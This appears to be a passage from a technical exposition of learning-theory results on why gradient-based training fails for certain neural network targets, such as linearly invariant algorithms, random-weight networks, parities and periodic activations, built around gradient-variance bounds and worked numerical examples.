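Shamir rules out algorithms with the answer W\* built in by requiring a symmetry. Suppose an algorithm trains on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and returns a predictor f(Wᵀx), then trains again with every input multiplied by a d × d matrix M and the labels unchanged. The algorithm is orthogonally invariant if, for every orthogonal M (a rotation or reflection), the new predictor has the same f and gives Mxᵢ the same output as the old one gave xᵢ. It is linearly invariant if this holds for every invertible M, including matrices that stretch or shear the data. An algorithm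 that always returns W\* has neither property, because it doesn't adjust its weights when the inputs are transformed, so its output on Mxᵢ generally differs from its output on xᵢ.

Gradient descent on a fully connected network is orthogonally invariant. On a single training example, the gradient with respect to a first-layer weight vector is x times a number that depends on x only through the weighted sums. Rotating both the inputs and the starting weights by M leaves these sums unchanged, because ⟨Mw, Mx⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩. Each gradient step is then M times the original step, so the two training runs stay rotated copies of each other. Random starting weights don't rotate with the data, but a rotated Gaussian vector has the same distribution as the original. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, therefore define the symmetry in terms of distributions. Training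 on rotated data must give the same distribution of predictors as training on the original data and then rotating the predictor.

Stretching the data breaks this argument, since ⟨Mw, Mx⟩ = wᵀMᵀMx, and MᵀM is the identity only when M is orthogonal. Shamir's Theorem 1 restores the invariance with a common preprocessing step called whitening, which rescales the data so that all directions have equal spread and no correlation. Put the m training inputs in the columns of a d × m matrix X, and write its singular value decomposition as X = UDVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and D is diagonal with positive entries. Whitening multiplies each input by P = D⁻¹Uᵀ, which turns the data into

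PX = D⁻¹UᵀUDVᵀ = Vᵀ.

The rows of Vᵀ are an orthonormal basis of the space spanned by the rows of X. An invertible M recombines the rows of X without changing that space, so whitening MX gives another orthonormal basis of the same space. Two such bases differ only by an orthogonal matrix, which does not affect an orthogonally invariant algorithm. Gradient descent after whitening is therefore linearly invariant.

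### From one target to every target

Shamir's Theorem 2 shows that, under the random K-SAT assumption, no efficient linearly invariant algorithm can learn the fixed target W\* on every input distribution. This holds even if the algorithm trains a larger network or returns a different kind of predictor. Shamir states the theorem for any number of hidden neurons that grows with d, but it relies on a halfspace result from Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz that requires more than order log d neurons, so the theorem requires this too.

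The proof first writes each intersection of halfspaces as a clipped sum of ReLUs, one per halfspace. If the halfspace ⟨vᵢ, x⟩ ≥ bᵢ has integer coefficients and x is Boolean, then max{0, bᵢ − ⟨vᵢ, x⟩} is 0 inside the halfspace and at least 1 outside. An extra input that always equals 1 supplies the offset bᵢ. The clipped sum is therefore 0 inside the intersection and 1 outside, so learning these networks is at least as hard as learning the intersections.

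The resulting weight matrix W might not have linearly independent columns. Appending k zeros to every input and a k × k identity matrix to the bottom of W fixes this. The identity matrix makes the columns independent, and the labels stay the same because the new weights only multiply zeros.

Next, take the fixed matrix W\* and any other matrix W of the same size, both with independent columns. Extend each to an invertible d × d matrix by adding an orthonormal basis Ŵ or Ŵ\* of the directions orthogonal to its columns, and define

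Mᵀ = [W Ŵ][W\* Ŵ\*]⁻¹.

Then W = MᵀW\*, and for every input x,

W\*ᵀ(Mx) = (MᵀW\*)ᵀx = Wᵀx.

The fixed network gives Mx exactly the label that the other network gives x.

Now suppose that a linearly invariant algorithm learns W\* on every input distribution. If we train it on examples labelled by W, with inputs from any distribution D, we could first multiply the inputs by M. W\* would then label the examples correctly, so the algorithm would succeed. By linear invariance, it makes the same predictions without the multiplication, so it also succeeds on the original examples, and we don't need to compute M, which depends on the unknown W. The algorithm would therefore learn every target of this form on every distribution, which contradicts the hardness of learning intersections of halfspaces.

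Invariance only concerns predictions on the training inputs, but the same predictions carry over to any new input that is a linear combination of them. Few new inputs fall outside this span, because in a sequence of m + 1 random inputs, at most d can lie outside the span of those before them. Shamir deduces that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, a new input falls outside the span with probability at most d/(δ(m + 1)). With d = 100, δ = 0.01 and a million training examples, this bound is about 1%.

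### The reduction in two dimensions

Let the fixed target have weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). On the four Boolean inputs it computes OR: its output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 everywhere else. Let the other network have weight vectors (1, −1) and (−2, 1), which makes it compute XOR. Separating rows with semicolons, the matrices are

W\* = [1, 1; 0, 1], W = [1, −2; −1, 1] and M = [1, −1; −3, 2].

M sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − x₂, −3x₁ + 2x₂). The OR network on the moved points has the same weighted sums as the XOR network on the original ones:

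| x | Mx | Weighted sums, W\*ᵀ(Mx) = Wᵀx | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, −3) | (1, −2) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | 0 |

Plain gradient descent behaves differently on the two datasets. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have inner product 0, while their images (1, −3) and (−1, 2) have inner product −7. After whitening, the inner product is −⅓ in both datasets, and the inner products of all other corresponding pairs also match. Whitening therefore removes every difference between an OR network on stretched inputs and an XOR network on a square.

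### How far the argument reaches

Theorem 2 doesn't apply to gradient descent on raw data. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, call linear invariance a strong restriction for this reason. Shamir had already argued that whitening is common and that popular methods such as Adagrad and batch normalisation approximate it. But the proof needs exact invariance, and an approximately invariant method might keep enough of the original geometry to tell the two datasets apart.

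The hard input distribution also depends on W\*, through the inverse in the definition of M. For each fixed target, learning fails on some distribution, but the proof doesn't show that this distribution is natural. The inputs can also be long. The theorem allows lengths of order d√(dk)/min{1, s}, where s is the smallest singular value of W\*, the least factor by which W\* stretches any vector. For d = 100, k = 10 and s ≥ 1, this is about 3,200, ignoring constants, while a Boolean vector of the same dimension has length at most 10.

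Two later papers prove hardness for a fixed target without whitening, but their targets are less ordinary. Abbe and Boix-Adserà use the function x₁ + … + x_d modulo 8, where each xᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Flipping the signs of some coordinates is an orthogonal transformation, so SGD is invariant to it if the starting weights are independent and symmetric around zero. If SGD could learn this function, it could therefore also learn s₁x₁ + … + s_d x_d modulo 8 for any unknown signs sᵢ.

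That more general task contains parities. Write sᵢ = 1 − 2aᵢ and xᵢ = 1 − 2bᵢ with aᵢ and bᵢ in {0, 1}. Then

s₁x₁ + … + s_d x_d = d − 2(a₁ + … + a_d) − 2(b₁ + … + b_d) + 4⟨a, b⟩.

Modulo 8, the last term depends only on whether ⟨a, b⟩ is even or odd, which is the parity function with hidden vector a. The other terms are easy to compute from x once the number of ones in a is known. Abbe and Boix-Adserà add Gaussian noise to the labels and assume that learning noisy parities is hard. They conclude that SGD on a fully connected network of any depth cannot reach a squared error of 0.0001 in polynomial time. This argument requires the noise because parities without noise are easy to learn.

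Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, need no complexity assumption, but their result covers a more specific algorithm. They train a two-layer ReLU network by gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step, using the correlation between the network's output and the label as the objective. For any fixed parity on a large enough set S of coordinates, that output-label correlation stays below e^(−|S|/18) with high probability. The gradients involve the correlation between the parity and a threshold neuron, and they prove that the mean square of this second correlation is below 6e^(−|S|/4) for Gaussian weights, so the training path is almost a random walk. Because the constants are large, the theorem applies only when |S| is at least about 1,650 for a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, trained for 1,000 steps with noise of variance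 1.

The target in this theorem is a two-layer ReLU network whose hidden neurons all have parallel weight vectors. A condition such as linear independence would exclude this target, so the theorem doesn't settle whether networks with generic weights are easier to learn.

### Random weights against all algorithms

Daniely and Vardi answer that question for distribution-free learning. They use the same clipped sum of ReLUs as Shamir, with order log² d hidden neurons, and draw the first-layer weights at random, so the learner doesn't know the target and can no longer simply return it. The weights can be independent Gaussian, uniform or ±1 variables, among other choices. An adversary then picks the input distribution, possibly after seeing the weights. Under the random K-SAT assumption, no efficient algorithm, gradient-based or not, achieves a squared error of 1/10 with probability at least ¾.

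The proof also multiplies the data by a matrix, but the learner does the multiplication itself, so the proof doesn't need to assume that the algorithm is invariant to such transformations. Given examples from a hard network with weights W, the learner draws a random invertible matrix M and replaces each input x with x′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹x. Since (MW)ᵀx′ = Wᵀx, the old labels are correct for a network with weights MW. If MW looks like a random weight matrix, an algorithm for random networks will learn from the new examples, and its predictor, applied to x′, also solves the original problem.

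The distribution of MW generally depends on the unknown W. Daniely and Vardi avoid this problem by starting from hard networks with a special structure. Each hidden neuron has its own block of inputs, and all neurons apply the same unknown pattern of +1s and −1s to their blocks. For example, with four inputs and two neurons, the weight vectors are (a, b, 0, 0) and (0, 0, a, b), where a and b are ±1. They choose M so that each of the eight entries of MW is a separate symmetric random number multiplied by a or b. Changing the sign of such a number leaves its distribution unchanged, so MW has the same distribution whatever a and b are.

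This rules out explanations of successful training that rely only on a property most random weight matrices have. Suppose that a property holds for at least 90% of random weight matrices, and that an algorithm learns every network with the property with probability at least 0.9. The algorithm would then succeed on a random network with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which contradicts the theorem. For Gaussian weights, linear independence and a smallest singular value well away from zero are both common enough for this argument to apply. Any property of the weights that guarantees distribution-free learning must therefore be rare among random networks.

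The inputs don't have to be extremely long either. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, the hard inputs have length at most d^ε/σ, for any small constant ε > 0. With the common choice σ = 1/√d, this bound is slightly more than √d, the typical length of a vector with entries of size 1. For some random convolutional networks, which reuse one set of weights on different blocks of the input, inputs of length √d are enough.

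### When the inputs come first

Hardness here depends on the adversary seeing the weights before choosing the input distribution. In *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) instead fix any distribution on inputs of length √d before drawing the network. The weights are Gaussian, with variance equal to one over the number of inputs to the neuron, a standard choice for starting weights known as Xavier initialisation. For any constant depth and constant error ε, a polynomial-time algorithm learns these networks on average over the draw, provided that the hidden layers are wide enough. Ordinary SGD on a ReLU network is one such algorithm.

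For a fixed input of length √d, the weighted sum at each first-layer neuron is a standard Gaussian over the random choice of weights. A polynomial can approximate the activation well on average over a Gaussian, even if it is inaccurate far from zero. Replacing every activation with such a polynomial turns the network into a polynomial of constant degree, which is learnable in polynomial time. For any particular network, the approximation fails on some inputs. A distribution chosen before the weights are drawn is unlikely to concentrate on those inputs, but an adversary who knows the weights can put all the probability on them.

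The running time is polynomial mainly in a formal sense, because the exponent in the general bound is about four million for a depth-2 ReLU network with ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. The exponent drops to a power of log(1/ε) for certain smooth activations, including a sigmoid and a smoothed ReLU. The restriction to constant depth also matters. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) proves that the learnability of random networks with sign activations falls exponentially with depth. It also reports experiments in which standard training methods learned shallow random networks but did much worse on deeper ones.

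### Slightly perturbed weights

Completely random weights are a strong assumption, since training presumably leaves some structure in a network. Smoothed analysis is a compromise in which an adversary picks the weights and biases, and then Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation τ is added to each. The learner's running time is allowed to grow polynomially in 1/τ. With high probability, the noise makes the weight matrices non-degenerate, with smallest singular values of at least 1/poly(d), so an efficient learner for non-degenerate networks would also learn smoothed ones.

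In *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Daniely and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues that learns non-degenerate two-layer ReLU networks, including their biases, in polynomial time on Gaussian inputs. They then show that, if local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient algorithm learns depth-3 networks on standard Gaussian inputs, even when the networks are smoothed or their weight matrices are all non-degenerate. In these depth-3 networks, the output neuron also applies a ReLU.

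The hard networks remain hard to learn after the noise is added because their critical neurons have a margin. Outside a rare set of inputs, the weighted sum plus bias at each of these neurons is either at most −1, which switches the ReLU off, or at least 2. The proof picks τ small enough that the noise shifts these values by at most ½, so the same neurons stay on or off. Since τ shrinks only polynomially with d, a learner whose running time is polynomial in 1/τ must still handle such networks.

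Two-layer networks become hard to learn again on some non-Gaussian inputs. Daniely and colleagues consider inputs whose coordinates are independently 0 with probability 1/√d and 1 otherwise, with Gaussian noise added to each. Under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm learns smoothed two-layer ReLU networks on this distribution. The positive result for two-layer networks therefore depends on a more specific property of the Gaussian than its smooth density and independent coordinates.

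## Why do gradients carry almost no information about a periodic target?

Shamir's theorem for smooth input distributions concerns targets of the form ψ(⟨w\*, x⟩), where ψ is a fixed periodic function such as a cosine and the direction of w\* is unknown. At any setting of the learner's weights, the gradient is almost the same whatever the direction of w\*, so following the gradient does not lead to w\*. The argument is simplest when there are finitely many targets.

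### The bound for orthogonal targets

Suppose that one of N functions, drawn at random, labels the data. Each function h satisfies E[h(x)²] ≤ 1, and any two of them are orthogonal, which means that E[h(x)h′(x)] = 0. The learner trains a model p_w(x) on the loss F_h(w) = ½E[(p_w(x) − h(x))²]. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the gradient variance at w as

Var(w) = E_h‖∇F_h(w) − E_h′[∇F_h′(w)]‖².

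This is the mean squared distance between the gradient for one target and the average gradient over all N targets. It differs from the noise in SGD, which comes from the random choice of examples.

Let g(x) be the vector of partial derivatives of p_w(x) with respect to the weights. Then

∇F_h(w) = E[p_w(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)].

The first term is the same for every target. The mean squared distance to a fixed vector is smallest when that vector is the average, so measuring distances from the first term instead gives an upper bound:

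Var(w) ≤ E_h‖E[h(x)g(x)]‖².

Each coordinate of E[h(x)g(x)] is the correlation between the target and one fixed function g_j. Bessel's inequality limits the total of these correlations over all the targets:

Σ_h (E[h(x)g_j(x)])² ≤ E[g_j(x)²].

This is a form of Pythagoras's theorem. If we split a vector into components along perpendicular directions, their squared lengths can't add up to more than the squared length of the vector. Averaging over the N targets and adding up the coordinates gives

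Var(w) ≤ G²/N, where G² = E‖g(x)‖².

For example, there are four parity functions on two input bits. Suppose g_j(x) = x₁x₂, which is 1 on one of the four inputs and 0 on the others. Its correlation with each parity is ¼ or −¼. The squares of the four correlations add up to ¼, which equals E[g_j(x)²], so the average square is a quarter of E[g_j(x)²].

Any two different parities on d uniformly random bits are orthogonal. Their product changes sign whenever we flip a bit that only one of them depends on, so its positive and negative values cancel. There are 2^d parities, so the variance of the gradient across them is at most G²/2^d. At d = 100, the gradient for a typical parity is within about 10⁻¹⁵ G of the average gradient.

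The bound also holds for classification losses r(y · p_w(x)) whose slope is at most 1, such as the hinge loss max{0, 1 − y · p_w(x)}. Since y is 1 or −1, the slope equals a term that doesn't depend on y plus y times a function of x, and Bessel's inequality applies to the second term as before. The bound depends on the model only through G, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't make its gradients more informative unless they become exponentially large.

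The same small correlations also limit methods that do not use gradients. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) shows that when the average squared correlation between a random target and any fixed function is small, linear combinations of fixed features approximate the targets poorly, and both correlational queries and gradient descent have trouble learning them. This average is at most 1/N for N orthogonal targets. The paper applies the result to DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) in n variables, which noisy gradient descent needs at least 2^Ω(n^(1/3)) steps to learn on arbitrary input distributions. The best known algorithm of any kind has a running time of roughly the same form.

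### Experiments with parities and images

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the parity bound on a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs. They drew a random parity, labelled uniformly random inputs with it and trained the network on the hinge loss. The network was wide enough to compute any parity, but its accuracy after a fixed number of iterations fell as d increased. At around d = 30, it did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

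At d = 30, the bound implies that gradients for different parities typically differ from their average by at most 2⁻¹⁵ G. Detecting such a difference takes about 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) examples, as many as there are possible inputs.

The bound applies only to a parity drawn at random. Researchers have trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to compute one known parity, the parity of all its input bits.

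A second experiment used images of 28 × 28 pixels, each showing a straight line with a random position, length and angle. A line that slopes upwards counts as 1 and one that slopes downwards as −1. The learner receives k images at a time and has to predict the product of their values. One convolutional network gives each image a score, and a second network combines the scores.

When the training loss also included the correct value of each image, the networks reached a good solution within 2,500 iterations for every k tested. When trained only on the product, they learned it for k = 1 and k = 2 but failed completely at k = 3, even after 20,000 iterations. Çağlar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio had attributed a similar failure in an earlier experiment to local minima, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute this one to uninformative gradients.

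Their theoretical model of this task replaces the images with k independent Gaussian vectors in d dimensions and the target with

h_u(x₁, …, x_k) = sign⟨u, x₁⟩ · … · sign⟨u, x_k⟩

for an unknown unit vector u. Two such targets are not exactly orthogonal, but the correlation between h_u and h_u′ is at most |⟨u, u′⟩|^k. It shrinks with k because the k vectors are independent, so their correlations multiply.

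A weaker form of Bessel's inequality is enough. If N functions with E[h²] = 1 have pairwise correlations of at most c, their average squared correlation with any function g is at most (1/N + c)E[g²]. For the product task, this bounds the gradient variance by G² times a quantity of order (k log d/d)^(k/2).

With d = 784, the number of pixels, and ignoring constants, that factor falls from about 0.09 at k = 1 to 0.004 at k = 3. The drop is large, but 0.004 is not negligible, so the theorem alone doesn't explain a complete failure. More direct evidence comes from a signal-to-noise ratio that the researchers measured at the start of training. They took the squared length of the average correlation between the label and the model's gradient, and divided it by the variance of that correlation across examples. The ratio became extremely small once k reached 3.

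### The cosine landscape

Parities take Boolean inputs, but Shamir's first example uses real-valued ones. The inputs are standard Gaussian and the target is cos(2π⟨w\*, x⟩). The setup favours the learner because its predictor has exactly the same form, cos(2π⟨w, x⟩), so it only has to find w\* or −w\*, which give the same function.

We can compute the loss F(w) = E[(cos(2π⟨w, x⟩) − cos(2π⟨w\*, x⟩))²] exactly. For any fixed vector u, ⟨u, x⟩ is Gaussian with variance ‖u‖², and therefore

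E[cos(2π⟨u, x⟩)] = exp(−2π²‖u‖²).

Now expand the square. Since cos²a = ½ + ½cos 2a, the two squared terms contribute

½ + ½exp(−8π²‖w‖²) and ½ + ½exp(−8π²‖w\*‖²).

Since 2 cos a cos b = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b), the cross term contributes

−exp(−2π²‖w − w\*‖²) − exp(−2π²‖w + w\*‖²).

Altogether,

F(w) = 1 + ½exp(−8π²‖w‖²) + ½exp(−8π²‖w\*‖²) − exp(−2π²‖w − w\*‖²) − exp(−2π²‖w + w\*‖²).

The loss landscape is a plateau at about 1, with a narrow peak at the origin and narrow pits at w\* and −w\*. On the plateau, the predictor does worse than always predicting zero, which would give a loss of about ½.

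The gradient is

∇F(w) = −8π²w exp(−8π²‖w‖²) + 4π²(w − w\*)exp(−2π²‖w − w\*‖²) + 4π²(w + w\*)exp(−2π²‖w + w\*‖²).

Far from the origin and from −w\*, only the middle term matters:

| Distance from w\* | Loss below the plateau | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.61 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻³⁵ | 4 × 10⁻³³ |

At a distance of 2, gradient descent with a step size of 1 would need more than 10³⁰ steps to move 0.01 units. Estimating the gradient's direction there would take more than 10⁶⁴ random examples.

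The difficulty is that the landscape is almost completely flat around its two global minima, w\* and −w\*. It has no other local minima. Shamir lists these two minima and a maximum at the origin as the critical points. The gradient also vanishes at every w perpendicular to w\* with length ‖w\*‖/√3, but these points are saddles.

In high dimensions, a random starting point is almost certain to be on the plateau, because two random directions are usually close to perpendicular. If w and w\* are perpendicular and both have length 5, they are about 7 apart, and the gradient has size 10⁻⁴²⁶. This is too small for standard double-precision arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. Some methods handle flat regions by rescaling the gradient to a fixed length, but this gradient is so small that any error in it would obscure its true direction.

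The learner might still hope to do better with a different model, but near-orthogonality rules this out. The correlation between two cosine targets with vectors w and w′ is

½exp(−2π²‖w − w′‖²) + ½exp(−2π²‖w + w′‖²).

Suppose w and w′ both have length ρ and the angle between them is between 60° and 120°. Then w − w′ and w + w′ both have length at least ρ, so the correlation is at most exp(−2π²ρ²), which is 5 × 10⁻³⁵ for ρ = 2. In high dimensions, exponentially many vectors can have pairwise angles in this range. The weaker form of Bessel's inequality therefore implies that the gradient variance is tiny for any differentiable model, as it did for products of signs.

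### Shamir's theorem for periodic activations

Shamir's Theorem 3 extends this result from the cosine to every reasonable periodic activation, and from the Gaussian to a broad class of smooth input distributions.

The activation ψ must have period 1, take values between −1 and 1, and have bounded variation, meaning that its total rise and fall over any finite interval is finite. The vector w\* has length 2r and a uniformly random direction. Since ψ has period 1, the target oscillates 2r times per unit of distance along w\*. The learner can train any model f(w, x) on the squared loss, provided that E‖∂f/∂w‖² ≤ G² at the point w under consideration.

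The condition on the input distribution uses the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a combination of waves exp(2πi⟨ξ, x⟩), with an amplitude for each frequency vector ξ. Let φ be the square root of the input density, and let φ̂(ξ) be the amplitude of φ at ξ. The density φ² is ε(r) Fourier-concentrated if waves with ‖ξ‖ > r account for at most a fraction ε(r)² of the total squared amplitude of φ. The theorem allows any Fourier-concentrated density and any mixture of such densities.

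Smooth functions have small high-frequency components, so ε(r) falls quickly for smooth densities. For the standard Gaussian, the squared amplitudes form another Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1/(4π), or about 0.08, in each coordinate. So ε(r) decays like exp(−cr²) for some constant c once r is well above √d/(4π). It decays much more slowly for a density with sharp edges, such as the uniform distribution on a cube.

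Under these conditions, and for d above some constant,

Var(w) ≤ c₂G²(exp(−c₃d) + ε(r) + ε(2r) + ε(3r) + …),

where c₂ and c₃ are positive constants that don't depend on the activation, the distribution or the model. For a Gaussian, the bound is of order exp(−c·min{d, r²}). For the uniform distribution on a cube, the sum is infinite and the bound is empty.

The first step of the proof is the same as for parities. Everything depends on the correlations E[ψ(⟨w\*, x⟩)g_j(x)], where g_j is a partial derivative of the model. The expectation is an integral over the density φ², and we can give one factor of φ to each function:

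E[ψ(⟨w\*, x⟩)g_j(x)] = ∫ [ψ(⟨w\*, x⟩)φ(x)] · [g_j(x)φ(x)] dx.

The Fourier transform preserves integrals of this kind, so we only need to compare the transforms of the two brackets. Only the first bracket depends on the target.

Next, write the activation as a Fourier series,

ψ(t) = Σ_z a_z exp(2πizt),

where z runs over the whole numbers and Σ|a_z|² ≤ 1. Bounded variation ensures that the series converges to ψ. Multiplying φ by the wave exp(2πi⟨zw\*, x⟩) shifts its transform by zw\* without changing its shape. The transform of the first bracket is therefore

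Σ_z a_z φ̂(ξ − zw\*),

which is a row of copies of φ̂ with centres at 0, ±w\*, ±2w\* and so on. For the cosine, only the copies at w\* and −w\* are present, each with coefficient ½. The copy at 0 is the same for every w\*, so it belongs to the part of the gradient that contains no information about the target.

The rest of the proof shows that rows in different directions barely overlap. Choose many vectors of length 2r such that every pair satisfies |⟨w, w′⟩| < 2r², which again puts their angles between 60° and 120°. For each vector w, let A_w be the union of the balls of radius r around ±w, ±2w, ±3w and so on. If A_w and A_w′ shared a point, two of their centres zw and z′w′ would be less than 2r apart. But for any non-zero whole numbers z and z′,

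‖zw − z′w′‖² ≥ 4r²(z² + z′² − |zz′|) ≥ 4r²,

so the centres are at least 2r apart. The regions A_w are therefore disjoint.

Disjoint regions play the same role here as orthogonal functions did for parities. The Fourier transform of g_jφ has a fixed total squared amplitude, so N disjoint regions each contain, on average, at most 1/N of that total.

A simple way to find suitable vectors is to set each coordinate to 2r/√d or −2r/√d at random. The chance that a given pair has too large an inner product is at most 2exp(−d/8), so we can choose about exp(d/16) vectors before such a pair becomes likely. The term exp(−c₃d) comes from this count, which is only about 500 at d = 100 but about 10²⁷ at d = 1,000.

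The copies of φ̂ also extend slightly beyond their balls. Fourier concentration limits both how much of each copy lies outside its ball and how much copies in the same row overlap. Copies z and z′ have centres 2r|z − z′| apart and overlap by at most 2ε(r|z − z′|). Adding up these bounds gives the terms ε(r), ε(2r), ε(3r) and so on in the theorem.

So far, w\* comes from a particular finite set. But the argument uses only lengths and angles, so it also applies to any rotated copy of that set. If we rotate the set at random and pick one of its vectors, that vector's direction is uniformly random, as the theorem requires.

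### The curse of dimensionality

The term exp(−c₃d) reflects the number of clearly different directions in d dimensions. The gradient depends on the target through correlations with fixed functions, and each function's limited squared amplitude is spread across all these directions. In two dimensions, at most three vectors can satisfy the angle condition, so the bound is useless.

Learning is also easy in that case. For the cosine target with ‖w\*‖ = 5 in two dimensions, sixteen starting points spaced evenly around half of the circle of radius 5 always include one within about 0.5 of w\* or −w\*. From that point, the gradient stays at about 0.14 or more until the learner gets close to the minimum, so gradient descent succeeds. In 100 dimensions, a starting point of length 5 is within even a distance of 1 of the solution for fewer than one in 10⁶⁹ directions of w\*, so it is impossible to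 try enough starting points to cover them all.

The bound requires both a high dimension and a small ε(r). If the target oscillates slowly, the copies at w\* and −w\* overlap with the copy at 0 and with those for other directions, so a single fixed function can correlate with many targets.

### From small variance to failed training

Shamir's Theorem 4 shows that when gradients have small errors, the little information available at each point doesn't add up to enough for a long training run to succeed, which small variance at one point doesn't prove by itself. At each step, the algorithm chooses a point w_t and an oracle returns a vector within ε of the true gradient, where ε³ is the bound on the gradient variance over all w. The algorithm may use all previous answers to choose its next point, so the theorem covers momentum and adaptive methods such as Adam as well as plain gradient descent.

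The oracle in the proof returns the average gradient over all targets whenever that is within ε of the true gradient. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that it isn't:

P(‖∇F(w₁) − E[∇F(w₁)]‖ > ε) ≤ ε³/ε² = ε.

The first point w₁ doesn't depend on the target. If the oracle returns the average gradient, the second point doesn't depend on the target either, and the same inequality applies there. After T steps, the probability that the oracle has returned anything other than the average gradient is at most Tε. So for any p between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − p over the choice of w\*, the oracle returns only average gradients for p/ε steps, and the algorithm's output is the same for all such w\*.

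The argument uses only the variance bound, so it also applies to parities. With d = 300 and G = 1, the variance is at most 2⁻³⁰⁰, and ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. For 99% of parities, an algorithm could take 10²⁸ steps without learning anything. Double-precision rounding errors are about 10⁻¹⁶ for numbers of size 1, which is far larger than this ε.

An output that doesn't depend on the target has to be a poor predictor. For N orthogonal targets with E[h²] = 1, the single predictor with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the targets, with an error of 1 − 1/N. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

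Like the statistical query model, the theorem assumes worst-case errors rather than the random errors of SGD. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD with very small batches and specially prepared starting weights can learn parities in polynomial time.

### Other losses and input distributions

Shamir's proof depends on the squared loss, under which the gradient depends on the label only through correlations. Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, proves a more general variance bound that doesn't need this property. The bound starts from a pairwise independent class of targets, meaning that for any two different inputs x and x′, the labels h(x) and h(x′) of a randomly drawn target h behave like two independent random draws.

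We can see why this makes gradients uninformative by writing one coordinate of the gradient as E[q(X, h(X))] for some function q. The variance of this coordinate over the choice of h is the average, over two independent inputs X and X′, of the covariance between q(X, h(X)) and q(X′, h(X′)). Under pairwise independence, this covariance is zero whenever X and X′ differ, so only collisions, where X = X′, can contribute to the variance.

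For well-behaved losses, Takhanov bounds the variance of the gradient by a gradient-size term times the sum of two quantities. The first measures how far the class is from pairwise independence, and the second is the square root of the probability that two random inputs are equal. Parities are pairwise independent on non-zero inputs, and two random d-bit inputs are equal with probability close to 2⁻ᵈ. The bound for parities is therefore of order 2^(−d/2), while Bessel's inequality gives a tighter bound of order 2⁻ᵈ.

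The collision term also shows how the choice of inputs can make a problem easier. Takhanov applies the bound to Learning with Errors, which underlies recent encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The task is to use labels with small errors to learn the map from x to ⟨s, x⟩ modulo q, where s is a secret vector and q is a prime. For typical cryptographic sizes and uniformly random inputs, the bound contains a factor of about 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. If every entry of x is instead below some number a < q, collisions are more likely and the bound is larger, so the gradient may contain more information about s.

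Earlier experiments with the SALSA attack are consistent with this. For sparse secrets of length 50, SALSA recovered the whole secret when a was 0.4q, but only 74% to 88% of it when a was 0.65q. Guessing all zeros would have scored almost as well as SALSA did at 0.65q, because 70% to 84% of the entries in these secrets were zero.

For periodic targets ψ(⟨w\*, x⟩), Takhanov draws w\* from a Gaussian with standard deviation R in each coordinate. In two or more dimensions, the gradient variance is at most of order 1/R², times factors that depend on the model, the loss and the input distribution. This bound holds for many losses and doesn't require a Fourier-concentrated density, but it is much weaker than the exponential bound for the squared loss. Ignoring constants, R = 1,000 gives a variance bound of 10⁻⁶. Theorem 4 would then guarantee only that gradient descent learns nothing about half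 of the targets in its first 50 steps. Takhanov leaves open whether other losses produce more informative gradients or whether the proof is too loose.

### Hard targets without bad local minima

The cosine example has no bad local minima, but its predictor is a single neuron with d weights. Furman and colleagues show that much larger models that can express parities can also have no bad local minima. They study tree tensor networks, in which each node multiplies the outputs of the nodes below it and passes on sums of these products, weighted by a small table. A 2 × 2 × 2 table can compute the XOR of two bits, so a tree of n − 1 such tables can compute the parity of n bits. Since these networks can express every parity, no efficient SQ algorithm can learn all the functions they express.

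The main theorem applies to any target that such a network can express exactly, including parities. Every local minimum is global if it is a minimum-norm point, meaning that no other weights computing the same function have a smaller sum of squares. This condition is mild for gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, because a path that starts at a minimum-norm point passes only through such points. Even without the condition, every point that isn't optimal has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. The main theorem has a computer-checked proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

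Furman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from very flat saddle points instead. They examine the network for the parity of n bits at the point where every weight is ½ and the network gives both answers equal weight on every input. The gradient there is zero, and moving a small distance δ away can lower the loss by at most a constant times δ^(n/2 + 1). For n = 64, halving δ reduces this bound by a factor of 2³³, or about nine billion.

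This saddle resembles the plateau of the cosine landscape, where a way down also exists but is almost impossible to detect. However, the proof covers only one point in the landscape of one parity. It doesn't show that gradient descent usually comes close to this saddle, or that such saddles make a randomly chosen parity hard to learn.

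## How fast must the activation oscillate before gradient methods fail?

Gradient methods fail on a periodic neuron only if it oscillates fast enough. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the target is cos(γ⟨v, x⟩), where v is a unit vector. Shamir's bound on the gradient variance is then of order exp(−c·min{d, γ²}), so at a fixed frequency such as γ = 1 it doesn't shrink as the dimension d grows. Gradient descent can learn the target at that frequency, so this isn't just a weakness of the proof. We can find the frequency at which learning becomes infeasible by expanding the cosine into polynomials and measuring how much of it belongs to each degree.

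### The Hermite weights of a cosine

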